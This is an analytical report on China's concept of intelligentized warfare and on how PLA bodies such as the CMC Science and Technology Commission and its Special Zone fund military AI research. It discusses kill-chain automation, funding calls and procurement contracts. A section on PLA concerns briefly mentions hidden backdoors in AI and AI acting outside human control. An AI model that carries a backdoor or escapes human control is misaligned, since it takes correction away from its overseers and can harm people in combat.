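# How China's concept of intelligentized warfare shapes military AI funding through the Defense Innovation Special Zone

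## What does the Chinese military mean by intelligentized warfare?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's name for war in which artificial intelligence processes information, supports or makes decisions, and runs autonomous weapons. Chinese officers expect it to follow informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which information networks link weapons, sensors and commanders. The concept matters for research funding because it describes the force that Chinese defence funders are supposed to help build. One of those funders is the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone, a programme that draws civilian researchers and firms into defence work.

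The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA and decides what kind of war it must prepare for.

In 2020 Xi summed up the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, explains how the stages build on one another. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization collects digital data from those weapons and connects them. The resulting force produces vast amounts of data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. The stages overlap, and the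 PLA began talking about intelligentization well before it had finished mechanization.

### War "on the horizon"

Official documents took up the idea cautiously. *China's Military Strategy* (2015), a defence white paper from the State Council Information Office, states that the form of war is "accelerating its evolution to informationization" (the official English word for informatization). That passage does not mention intelligentized war. The office's next defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), still describes war as evolving toward its informatized form, but adds that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

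The 2015 paper already listed "smart" and unmanned weapons among the world's military trends, but the 2019 paper introduced "intelligent" warfare as a form of war. Elsa Kania, who compared the two papers in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, translates the 2015 adjective as "intelligent" too, matching the official English of 2019. The 2019 paper also listed the technologies behind this form of war, with AI first, followed by quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, read the clause on intelligent warfare as a hint that Beijing had become aware of a new form of war, which seems to give it about the right weight.

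According to the same section of the 2019 paper, the PLA was still far from intelligentized warfare. It had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed to improve its informatization, and lagged far behind the leading militaries. The government aimed for general mechanization by 2020, basic modernization by 2035 and "world-class forces" by mid-century. It also called for faster development of an intelligent military but set no deadline for it.

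A white paper contains what the leadership is willing to tell foreign governments and the Chinese public about defence policy. The binding instruction to the troops comes separately, in the military strategic guideline. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, describes how the guideline works in *China's New Military Strategy* (2015), an article in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief. The CMC uses it to identify the main opponent, the region where war matters most, the type of war to prepare for and the principles for fighting it. Force building, training and war preparations follow from those choices.

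A turn to AI would show in the type of war the PLA is told to prepare for, where small changes in wording can be significant. In 1993 the CMC told the PLA to prepare for local wars under modern, high-technology conditions. It changed this to local wars under informatized conditions in 2004, and to informatized local wars in 2014. The 2014 revision changed only four Chinese characters, but one researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science called the change qualitative.

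The CMC adopted another guideline in 2019, the year of the white paper. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, checked official and semi-official Chinese sources for changes in the terms for any of a guideline's six components. Apart from the name, they found no change that would signal a major shift in strategy, and they call the 2019 version largely a relabelling of the 2014 one. The PLA's instructions were therefore still to prepare for informatized war when the government first said intelligentized war was on the horizon.

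It is harder to tell whether that has since changed. PLA regulations on military theory work still refer to the guideline "for the new era", according to a translation carried by GMT8 Press. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* describes what appear to be the same regulations, which require researchers to study how both informatized and intelligentized wars are won. Both details suggest continuity, but they are thin evidence because China does not publish a guideline when it adopts one. The speech that introduced the 1993 guideline was not made public until 2006, so a revision could already exist.

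Textbooks carry even less authority. China's National Defense University revised its *Science of Military Strategy*, a core text for senior officers, in August 2020. Joel Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021). He classes the book as teaching material, not doctrine, though its writers probably had access to the secret guideline. They wrote in the postscript that the form of war was shifting from informatization to intelligentization, and most of their chapters on each service required intelligentized equipment or capabilities. Yet the section on the character of war still concerns informatized local wars, whose intelligentized features were "becoming steadily more apparent".

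Wuthnow's reading of the book fits better than that of *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), which calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized war the dominant paradigm. A textbook cannot change the guideline, and this one treats intelligentization as a growing feature of the existing kind of war. It does show that by 2020 the PLA was teaching its future commanders to expect a shift toward intelligentized war.

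Bassler and Noon (2021) observed in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt an official definition of intelligentized warfare, let alone a formal plan. The details of the concept come from officers, professors and engineers who write under their own names and do not speak for the CMC.

### Why speed should beat firepower

The argument is mainly about time. A longer-range missile doesn't help if the target moves before anyone orders the launch. Military writers in many countries describe combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster acts before its opponent has understood the situation, so the opponent spends the battle reacting. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District, quoted by Wang and colleagues, writes that intelligent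 combat systems can shorten the loop and so make "instant kills" possible.

In this view, militaries still need firepower, and AI determines how much of it arrives in time and at the right place. PLA authors also want AI to combine reports from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, because commanders can't see the whole battle when their information sits in separate systems.

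Autonomous weapons let a military field larger forces. Zeng describes cheap unmanned vehicles, aircraft and submarines that divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm a defence with simultaneous attacks. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) expect unmanned systems first to match crewed ones in number and later to become the "main actors" in war. The case for autonomy also depends on decision speed here, because no staff could direct hundreds of machines one by one.

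In the mainstream version of intelligentized warfare, human officers remain involved in decisions. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues for keeping people involved because an AI model cannot take responsibility for what it does.

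If the faster and better-informed decision wins, the enemy's means of deciding become a target. An attacker can feed false signals, maps and videos to the other side's AI, plant malicious code in it, or strike the computing centres and power plants that keep it running. PLA writers discuss all of these, mostly as things an enemy might do to China. The people making the decisions are also targets, through "cognitive domain" operations, which try to shape what an opponent perceives and believes. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 military theory articles published in 2023 in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. It identifies four areas in which the articles' writers expect AI to transform war: battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations.

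This thinking reflects a hope of overtaking stronger rivals. Bassler and Noon found that theorists described intelligentization as a rare chance for "leapfrog development", and that one predicted *Star Wars* would become reality. In 2025, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at NUDT, wrote more soberly of opening a generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. The argument assumes that decisions are the slowest part of fighting, but not everyone in the PLA agrees. Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the PLA's logistics engineering university argue that supply speed is a critical bottleneck for large, rapid strikes.

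### One kill chain under two kinds of war

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target, such as a hostile destroyer approaching the Chinese coast, to striking it and assessing the result.

In an informatized force, a satellite or patrol aircraft detects the ship and sends its position over a data link to a command post. Analysts identify the ship by comparing the report with radar and signals intelligence, some of which other services hold in separate systems. Staff officers then pass the target to a missile battery already assigned to those waters in the battle plan. The battery fires, and another sensor reports whether the missile hit. The network carries each message in seconds, but people still have to compare the reports, identify the ship and choose how to respond, so other ships wait in a queue.

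In the intelligentized version, software merges the sensor reports as they come in, classifies the ship, separates it from decoys and estimates what its crew intends to do. The biggest change is in the next step, matching weapons to targets. Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, called this "order-dispatch" (订单派单) in *PLA Daily* in January 2025. It works much like a ride-hailing app matching passengers to drivers. Nobody picks the weapon in advance. The command system issues a list of targets in real time, and a decision-support program estimates what each available weapon could do to each target, assigns the strikes and links the units that will carry them out. If the destroyer turns away or a launcher drops out, the program can reassign the strikes. Gao and Chen write that the system closes the kill chain "autonomously", which leaves it unclear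 how much a commander would still approve.

Some of these steps suit AI better than others. Wang and colleagues judged that the AI systems of late 2025 could find and classify targets well but lacked the robust model of the world that ambiguous decisions to fire require. A force that automated those decisions anyway might give its enemy a new weakness to exploit. The intelligentized chain also depends more on the network than the informatized one does, because the program needs data on a weapon's position and condition before it can assign it. The third stage of modernization therefore needs the second to work first. Zhou Xiaoli of NUDT calls the battlefield information network the foundation of the kill chain, and a good deal of PLA research deals with bandwidth, delay and jamming.

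Much of this thinking started in the United States. CNA (2026), an American research organization, found that Chinese writers on kill chains closely follow American concepts such as Mosaic Warfare and Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and intend to adapt them to China's problems. These writers often describe what the PLA needs relative to American capabilities, implying that China must close its kill chain faster than the United States closes its own.

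### What PLA researchers study, and what worries them

Wang and colleagues give the most recent broad picture of this research. They reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in news and commentary, along with public statements by senior officers. The journals either belong to PLA institutions or regularly publish PLA-affiliated researchers. The review is limited because the team used each source to find others, some journals offered only abstracts online, and the team had no reliable way to tell influential papers from minor ones. The study is better evidence of what PLA researchers write about than of what the PLA does.

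Kill chains are the main subject of the research. The researchers work on AI for the separate links of the chain, on combining information across domains, on getting many autonomous machines to cooperate, and on moving data between them. The papers are narrower than the talk of instant kills suggests. They deal with recognizing a radar's operating mode, tracking ships, enhancing underwater images, planning a missile's path or keeping drones in formation.

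Logistics comes a distant second in the journals, but official media cover it in detail they rarely give about weapons. Local units of the army, navy and air force report using AI to manage warehouses. Researchers propose programs that predict how much fuel aircraft will need or when a part will fail. Some even propose humanoid robots that repair equipment in the field and carry 3D printers to make the parts, although Tang and colleagues concede that power supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms remain obstacles.

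The gap between plan and practice is also smaller in logistics, where Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI. For faster decision loops and cooperating machines, they found only conceptual discussion in the PLA's publications, with no concrete application or publicized result. The nearest thing to an exception is a January 2026 state television report that NUDT researchers had tested software that lets one operator control a swarm of more than 200 drones. Such a test shows progress in formation flying and dividing up tasks, but not that a swarm would hold together under enemy jamming.

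PLA authors know many of the obstacles, and such doubts are not new. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about the difficulties of developing and fielding military AI. In the later literature, the most basic complaint is a lack of data. The PLA has few real recordings of complex air combat, and underwater sensors and datasets are poor. Researchers therefore propose gathering more data from varied operations, generating synthetic data, and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. Synthetic data carries its own risk, because a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include.

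Another concern is the ability of commanders. The PLA has long criticized its officers for "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, understand a superior's intent or handle the unexpected. AI might help such officers, and Wang and colleagues think the PLA may try to use it for this purpose. But an officer who cannot assess a situation alone will struggle to notice when an AI system's assessment is wrong. PLA authors recommend standard AI courses, libraries of worked cases and systems that tailor advice to the user.

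Chinese writers also worry about flaws in the AI itself. Zeng and Li (2024) argue that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" instead of clearing it. Others warn of hallucinations, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons" in which a commander sees only the options the software has selected. Scholars add that AI can make errors so unlike human ones that its users fail to imagine them.

Wang and colleagues found much less about some dangers that Western specialists discuss routinely, including escalation, AI that acts outside human control, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An NUDT team did warn that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military intervention, but its example was an unnamed "hegemonic country". The PLA may discuss these dangers more than these findings suggest. Takagi found authors in the 2023 *PLA Daily* articles who acknowledged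 both loss of human control and unintended escalation. The RAND team relied heavily on engineering journals, which seldom address such questions in any country, and it acknowledges that the PLA may keep sensitive discussion in classified journals or leave it to civilian experts.

Foreign analysts have taken the concept seriously despite these doubts. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) advised the US military to begin preparing for a PLA made more effective by AI and autonomy.

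### The concept in 2026

The political push has grown stronger since the period the RAND study covers. In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the outline of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which makes the transition to intelligentized warfare a military priority, according to Janes, a defence information company. A *PLA Daily* commentator writing on the US-Israeli campaign against Iran went further and called AI-driven war a "turning point", according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The commentator argued that AI had entered the entire cycle of operations for the first time, and that the PLA should therefore speed up its own adoption.

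Other military sources have been more cautious. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reviewed official statements and theorists' articles around the new plan. It found warnings against treating technology as the measure of a modern military while the PLA still lacks enough personnel who are both technically competent and politically reliable.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Political Bureau, the Party's top leadership group. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further development of the PLA's network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". This was a clear instruction from the chairman of the CMC about what to build, and it was stronger than the passing clause of 2019. Xi set no date for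 the system, and Xinhua does not report any change to the kind of war for which the PLA must be ready now.

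## What is the Special Zone, and who chooses what it funds?

Xi can call for an intelligent military system, but lower-ranking officials decide which laboratories to fund for each part of it. Two bodies under the CMC make many of these decisions. The Equipment Development Department manages weapons development and procurement. The CMC Science and Technology Commission (军委科技委, "the Commission") steers frontier defence research and oversees the Special Zone (国防科技创新特区), which is not a place despite its name.

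### One department becomes two

Until the end of 2015, the General Armament Department oversaw weapons development for the PLA. It also managed the ground forces' own weapons, and Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, argues that it favoured them as a result. The scientists who advised on new technology formed the department's Science and Technology Committee.

Xi's military reforms broke up this arrangement. The department became the Equipment Development Department, with a mandate for "centralized unified management" of equipment across the armed forces, and its work on ground weapons moved to a new army headquarters. The committee became a commission that answers directly to the CMC. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a physicist who works on accelerators and high-power microwaves, led the committee and then the Commission. Cheung took the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious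 about original research in a defence industry that had grown mostly by absorbing foreign technology, but called this early judgment speculative.

*The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (The Diplomat, October 2020), by Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, gives the fullest English account of what the Commission did next. The reform made the Commission one of 15 organs directly under the CMC. Clay writes that it advises the PLA leadership on weapons development and pushes the military and the defence industry to work together.

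The Equipment Development Department funds later-stage work, but it also funds pre-research (预研), meaning defence research done before any weapon programme exists, so its funding overlaps with the Commission's. A university team with an idea for a new sensor could in principle seek money from either body. Evidence about one body therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other, even when their projects look alike.

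Foreign writers often compare the Commission with DARPA, the US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research. Both look for technologies that could change how wars are fought, and both are separate from the offices that buy weapons. But Clay judged in 2020 that the Commission lacked DARPA's vision and research prowess. The Commission's job is also broader, because it advises the leadership on weapons in general, while DARPA runs research projects. The Commission's work with companies is closer to that of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) makes that comparison for the "rapid response teams" that the Commission set up to deal with firms.

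### Who runs the Zone

Clay writes that the Special Zone "appears to be" a research funding programme sponsored by the innovation bureau of the Central Military Commission (CMC), so both the nature of the Zone and the bureau's role are Clay's inference. Clay states as fact that a National Defense Rapid Response Small Group, made up of CMC staff and Shenzhen government personnel, leads and manages the programme. According to Clay, the Zone has since 2018 become a crucial part of the CMC's effort to bring civilian researchers into defence projects, though it may have begun earlier.

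That last claim is harder to accept as it stands. The group is probably the rapid response team that, according to de La Bruyère, the Commission set up in Shenzhen in 2018, since the Chinese word for "team" in its name (小组) also means "small group". She found that more teams followed in Chongqing and Dalian. The teams organized at least six technology competitions between December 2018 and January 2020, and a "Special Zone Expert Group" appears among the co-organizers of the last four. So the Zone had its own experts, whom the organizers listed separately from the team.

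Both accounts could be right if the Shenzhen group handled administration and the experts judged the technology. Clay may also have mistaken the part of the programme that companies see for its management. Either way, the teams and the Zone worked together under the Commission, but it is unclear who had the final say over the Zone's money. The teams' published requests are not a reliable list of what the Zone funded.

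### Ideas sent in from below

In April 2020 the Zone invited proposals for what it called "Spark Topics" (火花课题). According to Clay, the only source for the call, proposals had to be innovative, have "disruptive potential" and meet basic standards of research integrity. Clay mentions no list of approved subjects, so applicants presumably chose their own.

Under the call, a project had disruptive potential if it could "seize the S&T high ground", if the military had an important use for it, or if it could revolutionize the way forces fight. Meeting any one of these criteria was apparently enough. Only the last resembles the PLA's argument that AI is changing the form of war, and it does not mention AI. A sensor, a new explosive or a better battery might all have qualified.

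The physicist would then have taken the proposal to an office in Beijing's Haidian district that the Zone had set up to receive proposals routinely. Clay describes the process only up to this point and does not say who read the proposals, how large the grants were, how many applicants succeeded or what a successful project had to deliver. This is a serious gap, because criteria this broad leave most of the decision to the reviewers. A reviewer who believed in intelligentized warfare could have favoured AI projects even if nothing in the call required it.

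The Commission opened another route on 12 September 2020, when it held its first "open house day" in Beijing. According to Clay, it had by then "verified and accepted" 755 ideas that the public sent in online or by post. Xinhua's *China invites public contributions to military technological innovation* (2020) gives the same number, but for research teams that had signed up and submitted ideas since July. "Accepted" therefore probably means that the Commission took the ideas in for consideration, and neither report mentions any grants.

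Forty-four people from universities, research institutes and technology companies attended and talked to the Commission's leaders, who told the relevant offices to follow up. Clay likens the event to the US Air Force's "Pitch Day", except that the Air Force signs contracts on the spot. The Commission planned to repeat the event every month.

The participants brought their own ideas, but the organizers chose whom to admit, giving priority to younger researchers and organizations outside the traditional defence industry. They also gave priority to "intelligent military technologies", new weapon concepts and disruptive or frontier innovations, so the Commission openly favoured AI at this event, as one of several kinds of technology. Clay presents the day as the Commission's own initiative and does not connect it to the Special Zone's budget, so the preference may not have applied to Spark Topics.

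The Equipment Development Department started something similar at about the same time as the Spark Topics call. It added a "Rapid Support" (快速支持) page to the military's procurement website, where outsiders could propose projects for "rapid assistance" or "rapid conversion". Rapid conversion was particularly meant to bring civilian technology into military use. The page followed a directive from the department to find, select and carry out advanced research projects faster.

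Clay could not tell whether Rapid Support had any direct link to the Commission's work but thought the timing showed "a degree of coordination". Timing alone is weak evidence of coordination, because two bodies under the same CMC could have responded to the same pressure from above separately, or even in competition with each other.

### Topics set from above

In most of the military research calls that Chinese universities post online, the funder publishes a guide (指南), a numbered list of the topics it will pay for, and researchers compete to work on them. Under the Equipment Development Department's rules for reviewing pre-research proposals, *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* (2017), applicants must hand in their papers in person. If a project's number and title do not match an entry in the guide, it fails the first check, before any expert has read it.

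Proposals that pass go to reviewers who do not know who wrote them. For smaller basic research projects, this review is final. Engineering projects and larger basic research projects also go before a panel, normally of 9 to 13 experts. No more than half of the panel may come from the department's standing specialist groups, and the rest are drawn at random. These rules are meant to keep insiders from picking their friends, but the experts cannot fund a good idea that is missing from the guide.

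An entry in a guide can be specific. *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a 2022 list of unclassified pre-research topics, includes an eye-tracking system that would let soldiers in urban special operations select targets and trigger commands by looking at them. The system has to take 30 readings a second, calibrate itself within 400 milliseconds and trigger the right command at least 90% of the time. Applicants choose only how to meet those figures. One winner gets up to 2 million yuan and 24 months.

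Still, a topic on an official list may have started in a laboratory. The state agency that oversees the defence industry, which funds research separately from both CMC bodies, asks universities to suggest topics before it writes its guide. Beijing Institute of Technology's procedure chart, *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), shows the university's research office collecting these suggestions and submitting them. The agency then examines the case for them, issues the guide, has an outside body review the proposals and makes the final choice. If the military's own funders collect suggestions in a similar way, officials approved the AI topics in their guides but may not have thought of them first.

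The Commission's rapid response teams also set topics from above. De La Bruyère counted at least 57 requests for technology between April 2018 and April 2020, usually for delivery within 6 to 12 months. In June 2019, a team asked for a heavy-duty deep-water manipulator within 12 months. In February 2020, early in the COVID-19 epidemic, a team asked for protective clothing that users could sterilize and reuse, and allowed 20 days. The teams also visited companies every month to look for commercial products with military uses, so they may have written some requests with an existing product in mind.

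In the competitions, the organizers set a task and measured how well each entry did. For a contest on urban communications in January 2020, teams placed their equipment inside buildings, across city blocks and in underground passages. Scores depended on how well the equipment carried video and voice and on the average delay. This gives an unknown company a fair chance if it is admitted. Another contest that month, on recognizing threats in surveillance video, gave priority to applicants who had already worked on ministry or provincial security systems. The Special Zone's experts were among the organizers of this second contest, although the priority rule is odd for an effort meant to find newcomers.

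De La Bruyère considers the teams a small programme in funding, staff and projects. Still, they are evidence that the Commission was stating needs and asking for solutions at the same time as the Zone was inviting people to send in whatever they had. No public source shows how the Commission split its money between the two methods.

### After the 2023 reorganization

In March 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会) to direct science policy for the whole country. Its name and abbreviation are easily confused with those of the military Commission. Cheung used "CSTC" for the CMC's body in 2019, while *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) used it for the new Party commission.

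The new body took over several coordinating groups that had worked under the State Council, China's cabinet, and it can issue regulations in its own name. One of its main tasks is to oversee military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into defence work and vice versa. This overlaps with the Special Zone's purpose, but Naughton and colleagues expected the new body to represent mainly civilian interests in technology with both civilian and military uses. They thought military matters would stay with two older bodies, the Party's commission for military-civil fusion and the "995" group, which has overseen priority weapons projects since the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They said it was unresolved how far the new body would absorb existing military technology groups.

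They wrote within months of the change, before the Party had announced who sat on the new commission, and they do not discuss the Special Zone. So there is no evidence here that the reorganization moved the Zone, closed it or changed how it selects projects, and no firm evidence that it left the Zone unchanged.

The Zone's founding date, budget and official research themes remain unknown, as does whether it still operates. Web searches for its Chinese name found no Chinese page about the programme, though such pages may well exist. In the self-published survey *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, Kim (2026), a lawyer, notes that primary sources on the Commission's budget, staff and projects also "remain thin".

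Readers could mistake other open calls, which are easier to find, for the Zone's. Shenzhen's municipal defence industry office (深圳市国防科工办) has offered up to 30 million yuan for work on posted topics in fields including AI, and it requires the lead organization to be based in the city. This is the city's scheme, although Shenzhen officials also helped staff the rapid response group. A research institute under China's industry ministry (中国电子信息产业发展研究院) is holding a 2026 contest that covers AI and unmanned systems. Its notice, *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026), invites seven universities with close ties to the defence industry. The contest shows that the state still looks for ideas in these fields through open competition, but it is not evidence about the Zone.

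In January 2024, China's patent office and five other bodies, including the Equipment Development Department, introduced a rule on patents from state-funded research. 国家知识产权局's *建立财政资助科研项目形成专利的声明制度实施方案* (2024) requires anyone who applies for a patent on work from a covered state research project, including a military one, to declare the project's type, name and number. These declarations could reveal a little of a secretive funder's portfolio, but the government keeps them for internal use and for now does not publish them.

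## Which AI projects has the Chinese military paid for, and do they fit the concept?

No public source lists what the Special Zone has paid for. Chinese scientists normally name their funders and grant numbers in journal papers, so the acknowledgements could identify its projects. Web searches found no paper that acknowledges a Special Zone grant, but they could not match exact phrases, so such papers may exist.

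Even a complete set of funding acknowledgements would give a skewed picture of what the military funds. Researchers on defence projects can publish only what security reviewers clear, so their papers tend to describe general methods rather than working weapons. A team might publish an algorithm for spotting ships in satellite photographs, but probably not its test results against a particular navy's decoys.

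The closest thing to direct evidence that the Zone funds AI is a January 2020 contest on recognizing threats in surveillance video, which the Zone's experts helped to organize. Automatic recognition would fit the early steps of the intelligentized kill chain, but the preference for applicants with experience of state security systems suggests policing at least as much as war. The project was also a contest rather than a research grant. One contest is too little evidence to estimate what share of the Zone's money goes to AI, or even to tell whether AI is its main interest.

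### Traces of the Commission's money

There is slightly more evidence about the Commission. *美国数据智能领域国防预研布局分析* (Liu Lingqi, Qin Hao and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges support from the Commission's "strategic pilot plan" (战略先导计划). Its authors worked at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, and at Tsinghua University and the National Defense University. The paper analyses ten American defence research projects that use AI to make sense of large amounts of data, some on basic techniques and others on how people and machines work together. It recommends that China strengthen its basic research, develop the shared technologies without depending on foreigners, and design military uses for the results.

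The Commission therefore paid for a study of what its American counterpart, DARPA, was funding. The subject fits the concept because, according to the paper, data intelligence is changing both equipment and theories of war. But the paper is policy analysis, and it does not show that the Commission later funded the technologies.

Lei Zhao of the China University of Mining and Technology, a civilian university, lists a more recent applied project on the web page *Research Projects*. The Commission supported the project, which was due to run from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026. The entry gives a project number but no subject, and classes the work only as "GF", a common abbreviation for *guofang*, or national defence. Zhao's school covers information and control engineering, which includes AI and many other subjects. The entry does suggest that the Commission was still bringing in civilian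 researchers at the end of 2025.

A supplier's customer list offers another hint. *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (王, 2025), a chapter from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, lists the Commission as a customer of Yuanting Technology (渊亭科技), a Xiamen company that sells military language models, databases of linked facts, and software in which several AI agents learn by trial and error. These products are close to what PLA theorists describe. However, Yuanting's customers also include the Equipment Development Department, the army, the navy, the air force and several weapons makers, and the chapter does not record which customer bought which product.

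### An eye tracker among the chips

Other funders publish more than the Zone does. The most detailed example is *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, the 2022 list of pre-research topics. It names no issuing body and nothing connects it to the Zone, but it resembles the Equipment Development Department's topic guides, so the department probably issued it.

The first of its 66 entries is the eye-tracking system for urban special operations. Users of ordinary eye trackers must first look at a series of dots so that the software can match eye positions to points on a display. A soldier in a street fight cannot stop to do that. This entry calls for software that works out the match through machine learning, without dots or the soldier's cooperation, and recalibrates itself as often as necessary.

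The system's estimate of where the soldier is looking may be off by up to 2.5 degrees, or about 44 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, which is accurate enough to select a doorway but not a door handle. The system may trigger a command by mistake at most 5% of the time. The winning team must deliver a prototype that works with an augmented reality helmet, then help the leaders of a larger project test it alongside other equipment.

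This is a modest form of human-machine teaming. The software works out where the soldier is looking, and the soldier still chooses the target. The main benefit of the system is that it frees the soldier's hands.

Six neighbouring entries contribute to the same larger project. They include a device that warns a soldier of danger through vibrations, a night-vision helmet and a three-dimensional battlefield display for command posts. The most expensive, capped at 5 million yuan, is for software that extracts the meaning of a drone's reconnaissance video, so that the drone can send that instead of the video when jamming limits the radio link.

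The seven entries have a combined ceiling of 23.2 million yuan, about 8% of the roughly 303 million yuan for the whole list. Most of the rest is for chips, electronic components and test equipment. A single general-purpose processor for data centres has a ceiling of 20 million yuan. AI software that finds defects in electronic components has a ceiling of 4.5 million yuan, more than twice the eye tracker's 2 million.

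These sums are upper limits on offers, not payments, and any classified lists may contain far more work on AI weapons.

The Equipment Development Department also pays for ideas that its officials did not specify in advance. According to 王, the department's open call "Huiyan Action" (慧眼行动) offers up to 2 million yuan for technology that still needs development, and up to 10 million for technology that could enter military equipment within one to three years. Applicants need an innovation that either has major uses in equipment or could lead its field. AI projects can qualify, as they could under Spark Topics, but they get no preference.

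### A swarm laboratory with an unknown funder

A 2025 guide from the 群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, a state-level key laboratory for swarm coordination and autonomy, looks much closer to the concept, but it does not name the laboratory's host or the source of its money. The host may be NORINCO, a state-owned weapons group. 王 lists swarm coordination and autonomy among the research fields of a NORINCO institute, and most of the guide's topics concern ground vehicles, which would suit NORINCO. Even if NORINCO is the host, that would not establish that the PLA pays for the projects.

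The laboratory offers outside researchers nine small projects, each worth at most 200,000 or 250,000 yuan. In one, groups of robots would learn to coordinate while jamming limits their communications. Others cover driving where satellite navigation fails, finding passable ground by day and night, and predicting how events in a city will develop. The researchers chosen mostly have to deliver reports, academic papers and code, so these projects are far from producing a working swarm.

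Two of the nine show how loosely a funder can interpret such a theme. One is for an airless tyre and involves no obvious AI. The other is about starting up an uncrewed swarm within seconds, although it is the only topic listed under teamwork between crewed and uncrewed systems.

### What the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024

Contracts are better evidence of spending than guides are. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices that the PLA published for AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used additional models to extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand. The notices cover military procurement in general and do not show what the Zone funded.

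Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The number of notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study's text gives the increase as 16%.

To identify the main suppliers, McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. They class 243 of them as "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. This group won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Universities and institutes also won 224, not counting those won by the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with deep ties to the PLA.

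State-owned companies still received most of the money. Their contracts were worth $242.9 million, and CETC alone won 90 contracts. Nontraditional vendors received contracts worth $100.8 million, about 26% of the disclosed total, and research institutions received $43.4 million. These shares are approximate because more than a third of the research institutions' contracts listed no value.

A nontraditional vendor may already have ties to security work. The most successful one, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped develop a mass voice-monitoring system and took part in government surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden links to the state.

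Some of the contracts closely match what PLA theorists want. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to develop a model for reorganizing the missions of underwater drone swarms. Northwestern Polytechnical University received nearly $167,000 for a "human-machine integrated intelligent decision control system". iFlytek Digital won a contract for a decision-support system, and a CETC institute received $5.1 million for an information system that combines and applies large amounts of data.

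Titles like these are vague. "Decision support" could mean software that recommends targets or little more than a searchable database, and award notices contain fewer technical details than the PLA's original requests for bids. The study also defines "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual reality, logistics and smart manufacturing. One of its examples is a system that simulates a drone's ground controls.

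The sample omits classified contracts, which may include the most advanced weapons. McFaul and colleagues do not treat it as representative of everything the PLA buys. The sample does show that the PLA has bought AI for many purposes, from civilian suppliers as well as its traditional ones.

### Language models

The 2022 list predates the boom in large language models, and the evidence about military use of them since then is mostly second-hand. 王 reports that the PLA developed a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, an openly available model from the American company Meta, but this does not show that any combat unit relies on it. PLA hospitals routinely use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help with administration, which has little to do with fighting.

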